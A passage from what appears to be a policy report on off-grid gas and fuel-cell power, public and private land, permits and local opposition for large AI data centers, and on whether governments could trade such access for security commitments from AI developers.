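These arrangements can change. Colossus 1 began on bridge power and later got a grid supply. Vantage Data Centers, which is building the Shackelford campus, is taking a similar approach in Virginia, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. The local utility said it could not connect the company for many years, so since September 2025 Vantage has run a data center there entirely on eight gas turbines. Other developers plan to keep their own plants as the main supply and add a grid connection later as backup.

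The choice also affects which officials have a say. In Texas, a data center that takes power from an existing plant may need approval from the state's utility commission. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, says both such deals approved by May 2026 require the data center to cut its consumption or switch to backup when ERCOT orders it, and the plant to return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes. A new off-grid plant serves only its data center, so there is no supply to return and no utility through which a government could impose other terms.

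### Shackelford County

Vantage announced the Texas campus in August 2025 and broke ground in December. w.media's *Vantage Data Centers breaks ground on data center campus in Texas* (2025) describes ten single-story buildings on about 1,200 acres, with a combined capacity of 1.4 gigawatts. That is *IT capacity*, the power available to the computers, excluding cooling and other overhead. Oracle will own the chips and OpenAI will use them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* puts the capital cost at $53 billion and the eventual computing capacity at the equivalent of 3.6 million Nvidia H100 chips.

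The power will come from more than five hundred 4.25-megawatt gas engines made by the Austrian company Jenbacher. Together they can produce over 2.1 gigawatts, about 50% more than the computers can use. The extra capacity presumably powers cooling and keeps the campus running while engines are down for maintenance. An earlier plan, reported in Construction Owners' *Oracle and OpenAI to Power New Texas Data Center Off the Grid*, had only 197 main engines and 13 spares, though that may have been a first phase.

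Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* put the site's working capacity at zero, based on a satellite image from April 2026, and Epoch AI still reported no computers running there in early July. On September 10, Holbrook and colleagues wrote that operations would begin imminently. Vantage had promised the first building for the second half of the year, and Cleanview expects most of the others in 2027. So even if the first building opened on schedule this autumn, the great majority of the campus has yet to open.

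Going from announcement to a first working building in about sixteen months would be very fast for a project of this size. Epoch projects that the whole campus won't be complete until the last quarter of 2028. Nobody knows whether a leaseholder under Biden's 2025 order could have met the order's end-of-2027 deadline, but the federal timetable was at least competitive with OpenAI's in Texas.

### Project Jupiter

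In New Mexico, the developers first planned to use gas turbines. On November 17, 2025, they applied for separate air permits for two plants, East and West. On paper, each was just small enough to avoid major-source review, which begins at 250 tons a year of any one pollutant. The West plant would have had 54 turbines and about 1.7 gigawatts of capacity. The East plant could have emitted 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year at full output, but the developers offered to accept a cap of 248.9 tons.

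New Mexico's Environment Department decided it could not enforce limits so close to the threshold. The developers lowered both caps to 245 tons. The department then accepted the applications as complete and announced that it intended to issue the permits. Others understandably had doubts, because a data center runs day and night, and if pollution rose in step with output, a 245-ton cap would have held the East plant to 47 percent of its full production over the year.

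The public sent in 7,155 comments. The state agreed to hold a hearing and postponed its decision by several months (Prokop, 2026, *NM environment officials will hold public hearing on Project Jupiter air permits*). The hearing on the turbines never took place. On April 27 the developers withdrew both applications and said they would drop the turbines and the diesel generators (Bowling, 2026, *NM Project Jupiter data center developers announce new plans for generating power*).

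Their new plan uses fuel cells from Bloom Energy, which make electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction without burning it. That cuts nitrogen oxide emissions to about 37 tons a year, some 92 percent less than under the turbine plan. Oracle (2026) also promised lower water use. But fuel cells still turn gas into carbon dioxide, and *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park* (D'Ammassa, 2026) reports projected greenhouse gas emissions of 10.1 million tons a year, about twice those of Albuquerque.

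Meanwhile the plant had no gas. The pipeline company Transwestern applied to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) in January 2026 to build a line of just under 18 miles to the site, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). Most of the route crosses federal land. The Bureau of Land Management approved about 16 miles of the route after a 14-day review, according to Pipeline & Gas Journal's *BLM Approves Green Chile Gas Pipeline for New Mexico Data Center*.

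*New Mexico Rejects Gas Pipeline for Oracle's 2.5GW Project Jupiter Data Center* (Oladimeji, 2026) reported in July that the New Mexico State Land Office had refused the pipeline a permit, citing water use, carbon dioxide and the small benefit to state revenue. Oracle said the project was still on schedule. Four days after that report, FERC's *Notice of Schedule for the Preparation of an Environmental Assessment* (2026) started a federal review of the pipeline.

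The contract called for gas by August 15. On August 14, Transwestern gave a new date of February 1, 2027. Holbrook and colleagues doubt the new date because FERC would have to approve the line faster than it has approved any comparable project they know of. They expect the first gas in April or May 2027 and the full 2.45 gigawatts in mid-2028.

The air permit also faced a court delay when the New Mexico Supreme Court paused the permit proceedings on August 23 without ruling on the application. On September 1 the court refused to let them resume even in part (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico’s top court denies Project Jupiter request*). It unanimously lifted the pause on September 17 (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*). KSFR's *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges* (2026) reports that the court rejected two challenges.

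The developers had won in court, but the state had to decide on the air quality permit by November 23, and the public hearing, originally set for October 19, would not begin until December 7. Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) found that neither the Environment Department nor the hearing officer would rule on this conflict. There was also new doubt about the pollution figures, because state staff had noticed that some estimated pollutant concentrations doubled in the latest modeling, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026).

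In early November the developer, Yucca Growth Infrastructure, revised its application and waived the November 23 deadline. It also joined the state in asking to postpone the hearing, according to *Project Jupiter developer waives air permit deadline* (Willis, 2026). *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (Gentin, 2026) reports that this was the first time the developers had wanted to slow the permit down. Because of the waiver, the state did not have to decide by November 23, and it appears not to have issued a permit by early December.

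Work on the power plant had not started by mid-October (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*). Cleanview thinks the campus will probably miss its 2027 target. In July, before the court stay and the latest revision of the permit application, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projected that the campus would have 1.75 gigawatts of IT capacity by the end of 2028. Holbrook and colleagues put the IT capacity at 1.3 gigawatts.

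Jupiter's developers avoided the utility's queue by going off the grid, but they still needed a right-of-way across federal land for the pipeline and an order from FERC to build it. OpenAI badly wanted both approvals, yet the Bureau of Land Management granted the right-of-way in two weeks without requiring AI commitments in return. Such commitments would have been awkward to attach in any case, because Transwestern needed the right-of-way and Yucca needed the air permit, and neither company trains AI models. A government would have had to make them pass the terms on to OpenAI.

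### Money, permits and gas

Developers could once reserve a place on the grid for a few million dollars. An off-grid plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity, much of it due early as equipment deposits. Lenders won't provide that much until a tenant signs a long contract. Tenants won't sign without a believable completion date, which the builder can't give until it has paid for the equipment. Cleanview found that Project Matador in Texas, which its owner advertised as the world's largest private power grid, had stalled because it had no tenant.

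Frontier developers have an advantage here because they and their cloud partners are sought-after tenants. xAI built its own power plant. Others pay a data center builder to supply both the building and the power, or sign a separate contract for each. With separate contracts, the customer may have to pay for a finished building that has no power, or for a power plant with no building to supply. Specialist firms such as VoltaGrid, which is providing the power in Shackelford County, sell electricity from on-site plants under long contracts with uptime guarantees.

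A gigawatt plant is hard to permit because its total emissions are high even when the equipment is clean. At 0.1 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, a plant running all year reaches the 250-ton threshold at 259 megawatts, about a quarter of what a gigawatt campus needs. Fuel-cell plants can be much larger and still stay under it. In Texas, a company applied on December 19, 2025, to build a 560-megawatt fuel-cell plant, paid a $900 fee and received authorization on January 14. It did not have to show that it had a tenant, a gas supply or fuel cells. Nebius, which is building a data center for Microsoft in New Jersey, switched to fuel cells after trouble with its air permit.

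Pipelines are also easier to build in Texas. A pipeline that stays inside the state needs approval mainly from the Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas, though builders may need federal permits to cross water. Some data center developers now build their own lines, but they cannot force anyone to sell a right-of-way, so one unwilling landowner can make them reroute.

Besides a nearby pipeline, the plant needs a *firm* contract, which requires the pipeline company to deliver a set quantity of gas each day. The company can cut off cheaper, interruptible service when demand is high. The gas contracted for the Nexus Hubbard campus would run about 750 megawatts of engines, while the pending air permit covers 5,230 megawatts. The developers may be negotiating for more gas, or they may have requested a large permit just in case. Either way, the permit alone would be a very misleading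 guide to how much power is coming.

### Labor and a jumpy load

SemiAnalysis estimates that the data center boom will be short 288,000 construction workers in 2027. A conventional combined-cycle gas plant, which uses the heat of its exhaust to drive a second turbine, needs boilermakers, and the United States has only 10,200 of them. Engines don't need boilermakers, but they do need electricians, whom the data center also needs. Fuel cells need the least scarce labor. The plants also need mechanics for as long as they run. Caterpillar engines, for example, need a partial overhaul after about two and a half years of near-constant use.

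AI training is difficult for a small power system to supply. Thousands of chips start and stop work together, so a data center's demand can jump many times a minute. At Colossus 1, demand swung by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, which put damaging stress on the turbines' shafts. xAI installed 150 megawatts of Tesla batteries to smooth out the swings. Gas turbines also burn less cleanly when demand falls below about half their capacity, so a fluctuating load can put a plant in breach of its air permit.

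A large grid reduces these problems through its size. The inertia of its many heavy, spinning generators resists sudden changes in frequency. The generators also supply the surge of current that breakers use to detect a short circuit. Engines and turbines can feed five to ten times their normal current into a fault, while batteries and fuel cells can supply only about 1.2 to 2 times theirs. If a campus runs only on batteries and fuel cells, the surge may be too weak to trip its breakers.

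Jupiter's redesign therefore replaced an air-pollution problem with an electrical one. Bloom pairs its fuel cells with supercapacitors, devices that release stored electricity almost instantly when demand jumps. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that Jupiter would need about 1.6 gigawatts of them, based on what industry contacts said about Bloom's usual ratio of supercapacitors to fuel cells. The design may well work, but the largest precedent is only 58 megawatts.

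### Why sold-out turbines did not stop construction

IFP's bargain relied partly on priority for gas turbines, which are still scarce. Data centers and utilities are competing for manufacturing slots, so the first open ones are after 2030. Developers have responded by buying other generating equipment.

Most went to piston engines like those in Shackelford County. Utilities want fewer of these, and their makers can expand more quickly. Jenbacher's parent company, INNIO, expects to raise its annual output from 3.5 gigawatts in 2025 to around 10 by 2030, and Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level. In 2025 SemiAnalysis counted 12 manufacturers with orders of several hundred megawatts for off-grid data centers. By September 2026 there were 22. Bloom accounts for nearly all the fuel-cell orders, at 3.8 gigawatts.

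Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* describes some odd substitutes, including refurbished industrial turbines, generators on trucks and a deal with a company that usually sells engines for cruise ships. One developer placed a $1.25 billion order with Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power product.

Developers who still want a standard turbine can buy a delivery slot from a speculator or a failed project. In the clearest public example, a slot sold for 16 percent above the original price, or 46 percent above it with all costs included. Applying the 46 percent premium to an entire power plant, which overstates the extra cost, would add $2.3 billion per gigawatt. That is a large sum, but tolerable if it saves years.

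This weakens IFP's bargain considerably. Priority for a turbine is worth much less to a developer that can order five hundred engines, and a government that wants commitments in return would have to offer something still scarce. Transformers and high-capacity switchgear may now be better things to offer, because data centers and every kind of power plant need them. IFP's plan covered transformers, and that part remains more relevant than the part on turbines.

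### Five billion dollars per gigawatt

Holbrook and colleagues estimate that selling access to AI models can bring in $100 billion a year per gigawatt, with gross margins above 90 percent. On those figures, a developer earns back the cost of a $5 billion power plant in about 20 days. SemiAnalysis sells research on this market and was an early advocate of on-site gas, which is a reason to test the payback time against a much lower revenue figure.

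Cleanview's estimate is much lower, at most $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. This is probably because Cleanview's figure is roughly what the owner of the computers earns in rent, while SemiAnalysis's is what a successful AI developer can earn by using them. Holbrook and colleagues report that OpenAI has signed contracts worth over $150 billion with Oracle for Shackelford and Jupiter, which by their count have 2.7 gigawatts of IT capacity between them. If the contracts run for about five years, OpenAI is paying around $11 billion a year per gigawatt, close to Cleanview's figure.

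A third way to value the time is by the cost of leaving finished hardware idle. Epoch's estimate for Shackelford comes to about $38 billion per gigawatt, or $9.5 billion a year over the four-year working life that IFP assumed for chips. The table shows how much time would cover the plant's cost under each measure, at the expected cost and at twice that.

| Value of a gigawatt in use | Value of one month | Time to cover a $5 billion plant | Time to cover a $10 billion plant |
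|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion a year (SemiAnalysis) | $8.3 billion | 18 days | 37 days |
| $10–12 billion a year (Cleanview) | $0.8–1.0 billion | 5–6 months | 10–12 months |
| $9.5 billion a year (idle hardware) | $0.8 billion | 6 months | 13 months |

Connecting a data center to the grid can take up to seven years, according to Cleanview. If the hardware is ready and the grid connection is even two years away, on-site power is worth building in every row of the table. The comparison also understates the plant's value, because it leaves out some value the plant keeps as backup after the grid connection arrives. But the result reverses if the wait is short or the on-site plant is late. Each month that all of Jupiter stands idle costs more than $1 billion by Cleanview's figures (for 1.3 gigawatts) and nearly $11 billion by SemiAnalysis's.

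On the low estimates, revenue of $10 billion to $12 billion a year, less $9.5 billion for hardware, leaves little to pay for a power plant and its fuel. A company with those margins might sensibly wait to buy chips until it had a grid connection. The rush to build makes much more sense if developers expect revenue closer to SemiAnalysis's estimate, or if they fear falling behind their rivals.

The value of a government's offer of grid power depends heavily on the revenue estimate. Grid power that arrives on the same day as the developer's own plant saves the developer at most the cost of the plant, around $7 billion for a campus the size of Shackelford. Grid power that arrives six months earlier is worth an additional $5 billion per gigawatt on the low figures and $50 billion per gigawatt on the high one. A government that can deliver power that early could ask for quite demanding security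 measures in return.

A grid connection that comes later, as backup, is worth much less. Some off-grid projects plan for their power to be available 99 percent of the time and expect a grid connection to raise that to 99.9 percent. That adds 79 hours a year, or a little under 1 percent of revenue, though sudden outages may cost more than the revenue from the hours lost. The government's best chance to bargain over an off-grid campus's power is therefore before the campus starts running.

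### Announcements, orders and working plants

Published totals for on-site power measure very different things, so those who call it a fad and those who call it the future of the industry can both find numbers to support them.

| Measure | Capacity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Planned worldwide, March 2026 | 114 GW | BloombergNEF |
| Planned in the United States, early 2026 | 56 GW | Cleanview |
| Firm equipment orders, September 2026 | 75 GW | Holbrook and colleagues |
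| Under construction, March 2026 | 7.5 GW | BloombergNEF |
| Operating, mid-2026 | 2 GW | Cleanview |
| Expected by the end of 2026 | 3 GW | Cleanview; Holbrook and colleagues |
| Expected by the end of 2027 | 5–13 GW | Cleanview |

BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, drew its 114 gigawatts from permits, news reports and company announcements. Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) notes that almost 90 percent of the 115 projects are in the United States. Cleanview's 56 gigawatts covers 46 American data centers, and Cleanview identified specific equipment deals for about two-thirds of them. Both totals include announced projects that will never be built.

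Orders are better evidence, because the buyer has committed money. Firm orders exceed Cleanview's total for everything planned because Cleanview made its count months earlier, and customers ordered about 20 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2026 alone. Orders include spare machines, so 75 gigawatts of equipment will support considerably less than 75 gigawatts of computing. Some buyers will fail to get a permit or a gas supply and will resell their equipment.

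Far less capacity is already running. Cleanview counted 2 gigawatts, of which xAI had 1.5, much of it from trailer-mounted turbines that it has since agreed to remove. Experience of running a large AI data center on its own power comes mostly from one company over about two years, and hardly any of it comes from a plant meant to be permanent. Cleanview expects another six projects to bring the total to 3 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Holbrook and colleagues give the same figure for the end of the year, but elsewhere in their article they describe the 3 gigawatts as already running.

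Cleanview expects 13 gigawatts by the end of 2027 if every project with a signed tenant opens on time. The total could be as little as 5 gigawatts, the size of one of IFP's proposed Special Compute Zones, if many of the projects run into delays like Jupiter's.

The customers now include nearly every leading American developer. Anthropic's main campus in Texas is to have more than 1.5 gigawatts of off-grid generation. Google, long the most reluctant of the large companies to use on-site gas, plans 930 megawatts of off-grid turbines at one campus, and Microsoft signed for more than 5 gigawatts of on-site capacity in roughly the first eight months of 2026. Any of them could use these plants to refuse a government's conditions. But a developer that wants every gigawatt it can get will fill its best sites first. Its alternative to a government's offer will then be the next-best site, which may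 be more like Jupiter than Shackelford.

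## Federal land compared with state and private land

A developer that has used up its best private sites can also look to public landowners. The Energy Department has been offering companies land at its nuclear sites since 2025, and by July 2026 it had announced data center projects at three of them. The department could have asked AI developers for security or safety commitments in return, but the terms it has announced are mostly about electricity. Only one campus has a published completion date, and it will be finished too late for a developer to concede much for a place there.

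### From a list of 16 sites to three projects

In April 2025 the Department of Energy listed 16 of its sites as possible locations for AI data centers. It narrowed the list to four in July and invited bids for each that autumn. The table below relies mainly on *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*, an analysis of the four invitations by the law firm Perkins Coie.

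| Site | Land on offer | Bids due | Already in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho National Laboratory | 44,000 acres | November 7, 2025 | Site studies and permitting work for new reactors |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | 245 acres | December 1, 2025 | High-voltage TVA transmission lines |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | 250–450 acres | December 6, 2025 | Transmission lines, water and long-distance fiber |
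| Paducah, Kentucky | 785 acres | January 30, 2026 | Transmission capacity, water and fiber |

The first project came from outside this group. In March 2026 the department announced a data center at Portsmouth, Ohio, another of its old uranium enrichment plants, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026).

In July the department's nuclear weapons agency chose Amentum, an engineering contractor, for Savannah River. World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) describes a 1-gigawatt data center with 2 gigawatts of on-site generation, which would use gas at first and advanced nuclear power later. So far Amentum has won only the right to negotiate a lease. The department announced its choice for Paducah later in July.

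### The Paducah campus

The Paducah plant enriched uranium from the early 1950s until 2013. The Department of Energy expects the cleanup, which includes treating a large plume of contaminated groundwater, to last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion. Private companies are to spend more than $100 billion turning part of the site into a data center campus, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026).

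Brookfield, an investment firm that reports more than $1 trillion in assets, will develop and operate the campus. NextEra Energy will build and own the power supply. Big Rivers Electric, a regional cooperative, will provide the electricity wholesale, and Jackson Purchase Energy, a local cooperative, will sell it to the campus at retail. The city-owned utility is listed as a "community partner". No AI developer is listed, so one that wanted to use the campus would presumably be Brookfield's tenant.

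NextEra plans 2 gigawatts of gas generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of battery storage for a 1.8-gigawatt campus. Tamborrino (2026) reports in *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky* that about 1.2 of the campus's 1.8 gigawatts would be for computing. Unlike the engines at Shackelford, NextEra's gas plant will have a grid connection, and the department says that surplus electricity will help lower bills in the region. The surplus looks small, because the gas plant would have only 200 megawatts to spare with the campus at full load, and shutting down a single large turbine for repairs could eliminate that. The batteries can shift power to the hours when people need it most, but they don't generate any.

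Kentucky's Public Service Commission still has to approve the agreement to supply the campus with power. The department expects construction to finish in 2031, while Tamborrino gives 2032. Both dates are slow compared with private projects. Epoch AI expects the Shackelford campus to be finished a little over three years after Vantage announced it, whereas Paducah will take at least four and a half years. Based on Cleanview's estimate of AI data center revenue, each year of delay to 1.2 gigawatts of computing would cost at least $12 billion.

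The comparison may be unfair to Paducah, because a developer cares more about when the first building opens than when the last one does, and the department gave no date for the first. The project may also be slow because of its gas plant rather than federal ownership. A plant of this size probably needs large turbines, which would be just as hard to get for a project on private land.

Still, the department had hoped to move faster. It told bidders to expect six to 18 months of development and one or two years of construction for the data center itself. Even if both steps had taken the longest time estimated, Paducah's computers would have been running by early 2030. The department also took almost nine months to go from inviting bids to announcing the partners, while Mississippi took about eight months to process xAI's whole air permit.

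### Terms of the federal offer

The department wanted bidders to supply their own funding and electricity. At Idaho, companies would have to pay for, build, run and eventually dismantle the project, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects*. They would also have to negotiate their own grid connections. Perkins Coie found much the same terms at the other sites, with leases that offer the land "as is, where is", so a leaseholder takes on old nuclear land in whatever condition it is in.

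The department said it would judge bids on the readiness of the technology, the bidder's finances and its plans for getting permits. It preferred nuclear and geothermal power, although the Paducah and Savannah River projects will both start with gas.

Bidders for Paducah also had to submit security plans, according to a summary of the Department of Energy's *Commercial AI & Energy Generation Infrastructure Program Request for Offer*. These plans are the closest the program comes to the commitments that matter for AI risk, but they probably cover fences, guards and site access. Neither that summary nor Perkins Coie's analysis mentions protecting model weights or letting the government test models, both of which Biden's January 2025 order would have written into the lease.

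The government did get a promise about electricity bills. The department presents Paducah as an example of Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge because the campus is to have more generation and storage than it needs. The pledge is nonbinding, as Tamborrino notes, but Kentucky's regulators could turn parts of it into enforceable terms when they review the power agreement. The administration was therefore willing to ask for something in return for federal land, and it chose to ask for cheaper power, which voters notice.

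When the department writes the leases, it could still require Brookfield to pass security duties on to any developer that rents space, much as commercial landlords bind subtenants. That would be simpler than attaching AI terms to Project Jupiter's gas pipeline. But Brookfield would have good reason to resist, because every added duty could put off a possible tenant, and a campus of this size is worth very little without one.

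### Project Matador

Fermi America's Project Matador, near Amarillo, Texas, had almost everything it needed except a tenant. Rick Perry, a former governor of Texas and Trump's first energy secretary, co-founded the company with Toby Neugebauer, an energy investor who became its chief executive. They first named the project after Trump and planned for 11 gigawatts of power, later increased to 17.

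The land belongs to the Texas Tech University System, a state agency and a group of universities. It lies beside Pantex, a federal nuclear weapons plant, and the system had already leased much of it to the federal government, according to Fortune's *Feud between AI power startup Fermi and its fired CEO* (2026). State law allows the system to lease out its property. In May 2025 the system signed its *Ground Lease Agreement* (2025) with Fermi for about 5,769 acres. Existing leases on that land had to end first.

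Fermi has the land for 99 years. Lubbock Lights' *Texas Tech, Fermi team up on Project Matador* reports that Fermi argued in its nuclear license application that being beside Pantex would help with both security and permits, because the area had already gone through environmental review. If that's right, this state-owned land offered two of the main advantages of federal land.

Fermi's rent is low. It starts at $1.2 million in the first year, reaches $3.5 million by the fifth and then rises 3 percent a year, according to Lubbock Lights' *Fermi fight going all out for control of massive project*. Fermi also owes Texas Tech 1 percent a year of the appraised value of the data centers, up to $30 million, and a share of its water and electricity sales. Excluding the share of sales, Texas Tech could collect at most $33.5 million in the fifth year. By Cleanview's estimate, one gigawatt of AI computing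 brings in that much in a little over a day.

Fermi reportedly had help from Washington as well. According to Cleanview's *Fermi America (Project Matador)*, Neugebauer told investors that Energy Secretary Chris Wright and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum had personally helped it secure Siemens turbines during trade talks with Germany. He had reason to exaggerate his connections. But if the account is accurate, the government gave Fermi the kind of help that IFP wanted it to trade for security commitments, without getting any in return.

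In February 2026, Texas regulators approved 93 gas turbines for the site despite residents' objections (Plautz, 2026, *Texas approves data center behemoth's massive gas power play*). Fermi also had an agreement for 200 megawatts from the grid and deals for about 2 gigawatts of generating equipment, though more than half of that equipment was covered only by a letter of intent.

In November 2025 Fermi announced that an unnamed tenant with a strong credit rating would put $150 million toward construction. Neugebauer told a reporter that the tenant was Amazon, but Fermi then denied it. The tenant ended the agreement on December 11, before Fermi had drawn any of the money, and Fermi's shares fell 34 percent.

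Fermi had raised about $746 million by going public, roughly 15 percent of what a 1-gigawatt off-grid power plant costs. It needed lenders for the rest, and they wanted it to have a tenant first. In March 2026 the chief financial officer told investors that Fermi would not spend heavily on construction until it had one, and that it might have to give up its turbines to save cash. Satellite images from April, when the first million square feet of data center were due to open, show little more than cleared ground. Fermi still had no tenant by the middle of the year.

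A developer about to install tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips needs a builder that will finish on time, and Fermi had never run a data center. Jigar Shah, who ran the Energy Department's loan office under Biden, thought projects like this were plainly not viable, according to Energy Connects' *Nuclear AI Startup Fermi Promised Land and Ample Power*. State ownership of the land doesn't seem to have been the problem. Fermi had land, a permit and political allies, and these were not enough, which is a reason to doubt that federal land would get developers to negotiate.

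### How much a landlord can demand

Matador's troubles also show how much power a landlord can have over a tenant. In March 2026 Politico reported that Neugebauer had accosted the commerce secretary at a conference. Texas Tech told Fermi it considered this a potential default under the lease and demanded his removal, according to a company filing quoted in Lubbock Lights' *Fired Fermi CEO Toby Neugebauer claims Cody Campbell caused his removal*. He was out by April 17. Fermi's board said it had dismissed him for serious misconduct, while Neugebauer blames Campbell, the chair of Texas Tech's board.

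A lease lasts for decades and can cover almost anything the two sides agree to, whereas an air regulator could hardly have demanded a new chief executive. The landlord also gets new chances to bargain when the tenant falls behind. After Neugebauer left, Texas Tech's chancellor said the system was discussing extending some of the lease's deadlines, according to ANS's *CEO and CFO of Fermi America step down* (2026). A federal lease with duties on model weights would give the Energy Department similar leverage over a data center without a new law.

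However, Fermi was an unusually weak tenant. It had one site and no customers, so losing the lease would have ended the company. A leading AI developer has many sites and can refuse to sign in the first place. It would also foresee that the landlord could make new demands once the building was full of chips. That danger adds to *C*, the cost of accepting the government's commitments. A developer will therefore agree to less at the start if the government keeps more freedom to change the terms later.

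A landlord's power may also serve the private interests of the people who wield it. According to records described by Goldenstein (2026) in *Texas Tech chair pushed Fermi data center for lucrative deals*, Campbell pressed Neugebauer for a controlling role in Fermi and for a contract for his own oil and gas company, worth millions of dollars in stock options. Developers, and anyone who wants the conditions to be about safety, have reason to prefer narrow, published conditions to a landlord with broad discretion.

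States can also refuse to let developers use their land. New Mexico's State Land Office denied a permit for Project Jupiter's pipeline, although the project had the money and customers that Matador lacked.

### Buying or renting private land

Most developers never need to deal with a public landlord. Texas alone had at least 248 planned data center projects in June 2026 (Foxhall, Mahajan and Ford, 2026, *A data center boom is coming to Texas. See where they're going*). Many will never open, but the number gives an idea of how many landowners and builders are competing for tenants.

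The ordinary route can be fast for a small project. *Giga Energy signs USD $1 billion Texas data centre lease* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that Giga Energy began building a 60-megawatt data center on about 30 acres of Hunt County, Texas, in July 2026 and expects it to be ready in spring 2027. An unnamed AI cloud company signed a ten-year lease worth $1 billion to use it. A developer would need 30 such data centers to match Paducah. They could run models for users but would be a poor substitute for one large training cluster.

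The Hunt County lease costs about $1.7 billion a year per gigawatt, and Fermi hoped for $1.5 billion. Cleanview estimates that the computers in such a building bring in $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. A year of free rent from a government in a finished building would therefore be worth only about as much to the developer as starting two months sooner. Cheap land without a building is worth far less.

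Amazon is preparing a large site in Somervell County, Texas, on land owned by the power company Vistra, according to *Amazon says site preparation is underway for Somervell County data-center campus* (Losek, 2026). The county has the Comanche Peak nuclear plant. A private company can therefore offer a large site near heavy transmission lines, which is much of what the Energy Department is advertising.

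A state can set conditions for private land too. In December 2026 Pennsylvania signed binding agreements with Amazon and the data center company QTS for four projects, according to AiSeek's *Amazon and QTS sign GRID agreements for four Pennsylvania data center projects* (2026), a news summary. The companies made commitments on power costs, jobs and investment, and each site must get at least 32 percent of its power from clean sources by 2036. A violation can cost $25,000 a day, less than 0.1 percent of what a gigawatt of computing earns in a day. The agreements are a step toward permits, which each project still has to obtain.

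Pennsylvania's approach is closer to a conditional input than anything in the Energy Department's program, but its terms aren't about AI either. A federal bargain could use the same form, but the penalty would have to be much larger, since a year of Pennsylvania's penalty would cost a developer about $9 million.

### Transmission lines, guards and permits

The strongest practical argument for federal land is that some of it already has large transmission lines. Perkins Coie considers grid connections and access to transmission the biggest weak points for large new power plants, and finds Paducah especially attractive for that reason. But data center developers still need an agreement with the utility to use those lines, and at Paducah they are also building an entire power plant.

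Guarded land may be worth more to the government than to the developer. Savannah River and Oak Ridge are working nuclear complexes, and putting a data center inside one could make it harder for a spy or saboteur to reach the computers. It would do much less to stop someone from breaking in over a network or recruiting an employee. Perkins Coie warns that safety rules and overlapping scientific work at Oak Ridge could burden the tenant. A developer that already wanted top-level protection might still welcome such a site, but one in a hurry would probably see it as another source of delay.

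Projects on federal land are still subject to federal permit requirements. Perkins Coie expects them to need reviews under NEPA, the historic preservation law and the law on cleaning up hazardous waste sites. A developer using private money to build on uncontaminated private land may avoid most of these reviews.

The Bureau of Land Management has far more land to offer, mostly in the West, but much of it is a long way from power lines. The bureau approved its first AI data center in June 2026, and Groetzinger questioned whether such approvals are legal. A developer would have to weigh that legal risk against the speed the bureau showed with Project Jupiter's pipeline.

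### Local opposition and the November ballot measures

Federal land could be worth much more if towns and counties stopped accepting data centers. The administration appears to have this in mind. *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026), a digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, excerpts a July 2026 news report that lists overcoming local opposition among the officials' aims. Local zoning rules generally do not bind the federal government on its own land, but it is less clear how far that protection covers a private company leasing the land, and the answer may differ from site to site.

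On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers and sided against the industry in nearly every one, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that opponents worried about utility bills, water and air pollution.

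Companies had already begun to respond. In October, when there were about 100 proposed bans, Amazon gave up its secret agreements with local governments and promised more than $1 billion over five years to the communities that host its data centers (Shilov, 2026, *Amazon ends secret data center pacts and pledges $1 billion*). That is about $200 million a year across all of those communities. One gigawatt of AI computing brings in that much in about a week. Developers can easily afford to pay communities, but the votes suggest that money often can't win people over, at least once a town has organized against a project.

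But a local ban usually moves a data center somewhere else. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, and a developer needs only a few that have gas or transmission and are willing to host it. xAI crossed a state line to site its turbines. Losek reported on Amazon's site work in Somervell County nine days after the November votes. Local refusals make the search for land slower and more expensive, and may rule out some of the best sites, but so far developers still have plenty of choice.

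The federal projects have not yet shown that they can overcome local opposition, either. Andy Barr, a Kentucky congressman who lobbied the energy secretary for the Paducah project, said that state and local officials strongly supported it. If they had opposed it, they could have hindered it even without any power over the land, because the campus depends on a local cooperative for its electricity and on state regulators to approve the supply. Gas pipelines and new transmission lines also have to cross other people's property to reach a federal site.

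The ballot measures probably make federal land somewhat more valuable, mainly to developers that want several gigawatts in one place. Statewide bans would raise its value much more than town votes, because a developer couldn't avoid them by moving to the next county. If the federal government could then offer a site with power, it might be able to ask for serious security commitments in return. But it would also be imposing a data center on people who had voted against it, and those commitments wouldn't resolve their complaints about bills, water and air.

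## Building abroad: the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi

A developer can avoid American utilities, towns and landlords by building in another country. OpenAI is trying this in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), where a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE will be the first part of a 5-gigawatt campus. For a little over a year, the project's chips needed US export licenses, and most of the conditions Washington attached to those licenses applied to the UAE. In July 2026, Washington dropped the license requirement for many of the companies involved.

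### Land, power, permits and state money

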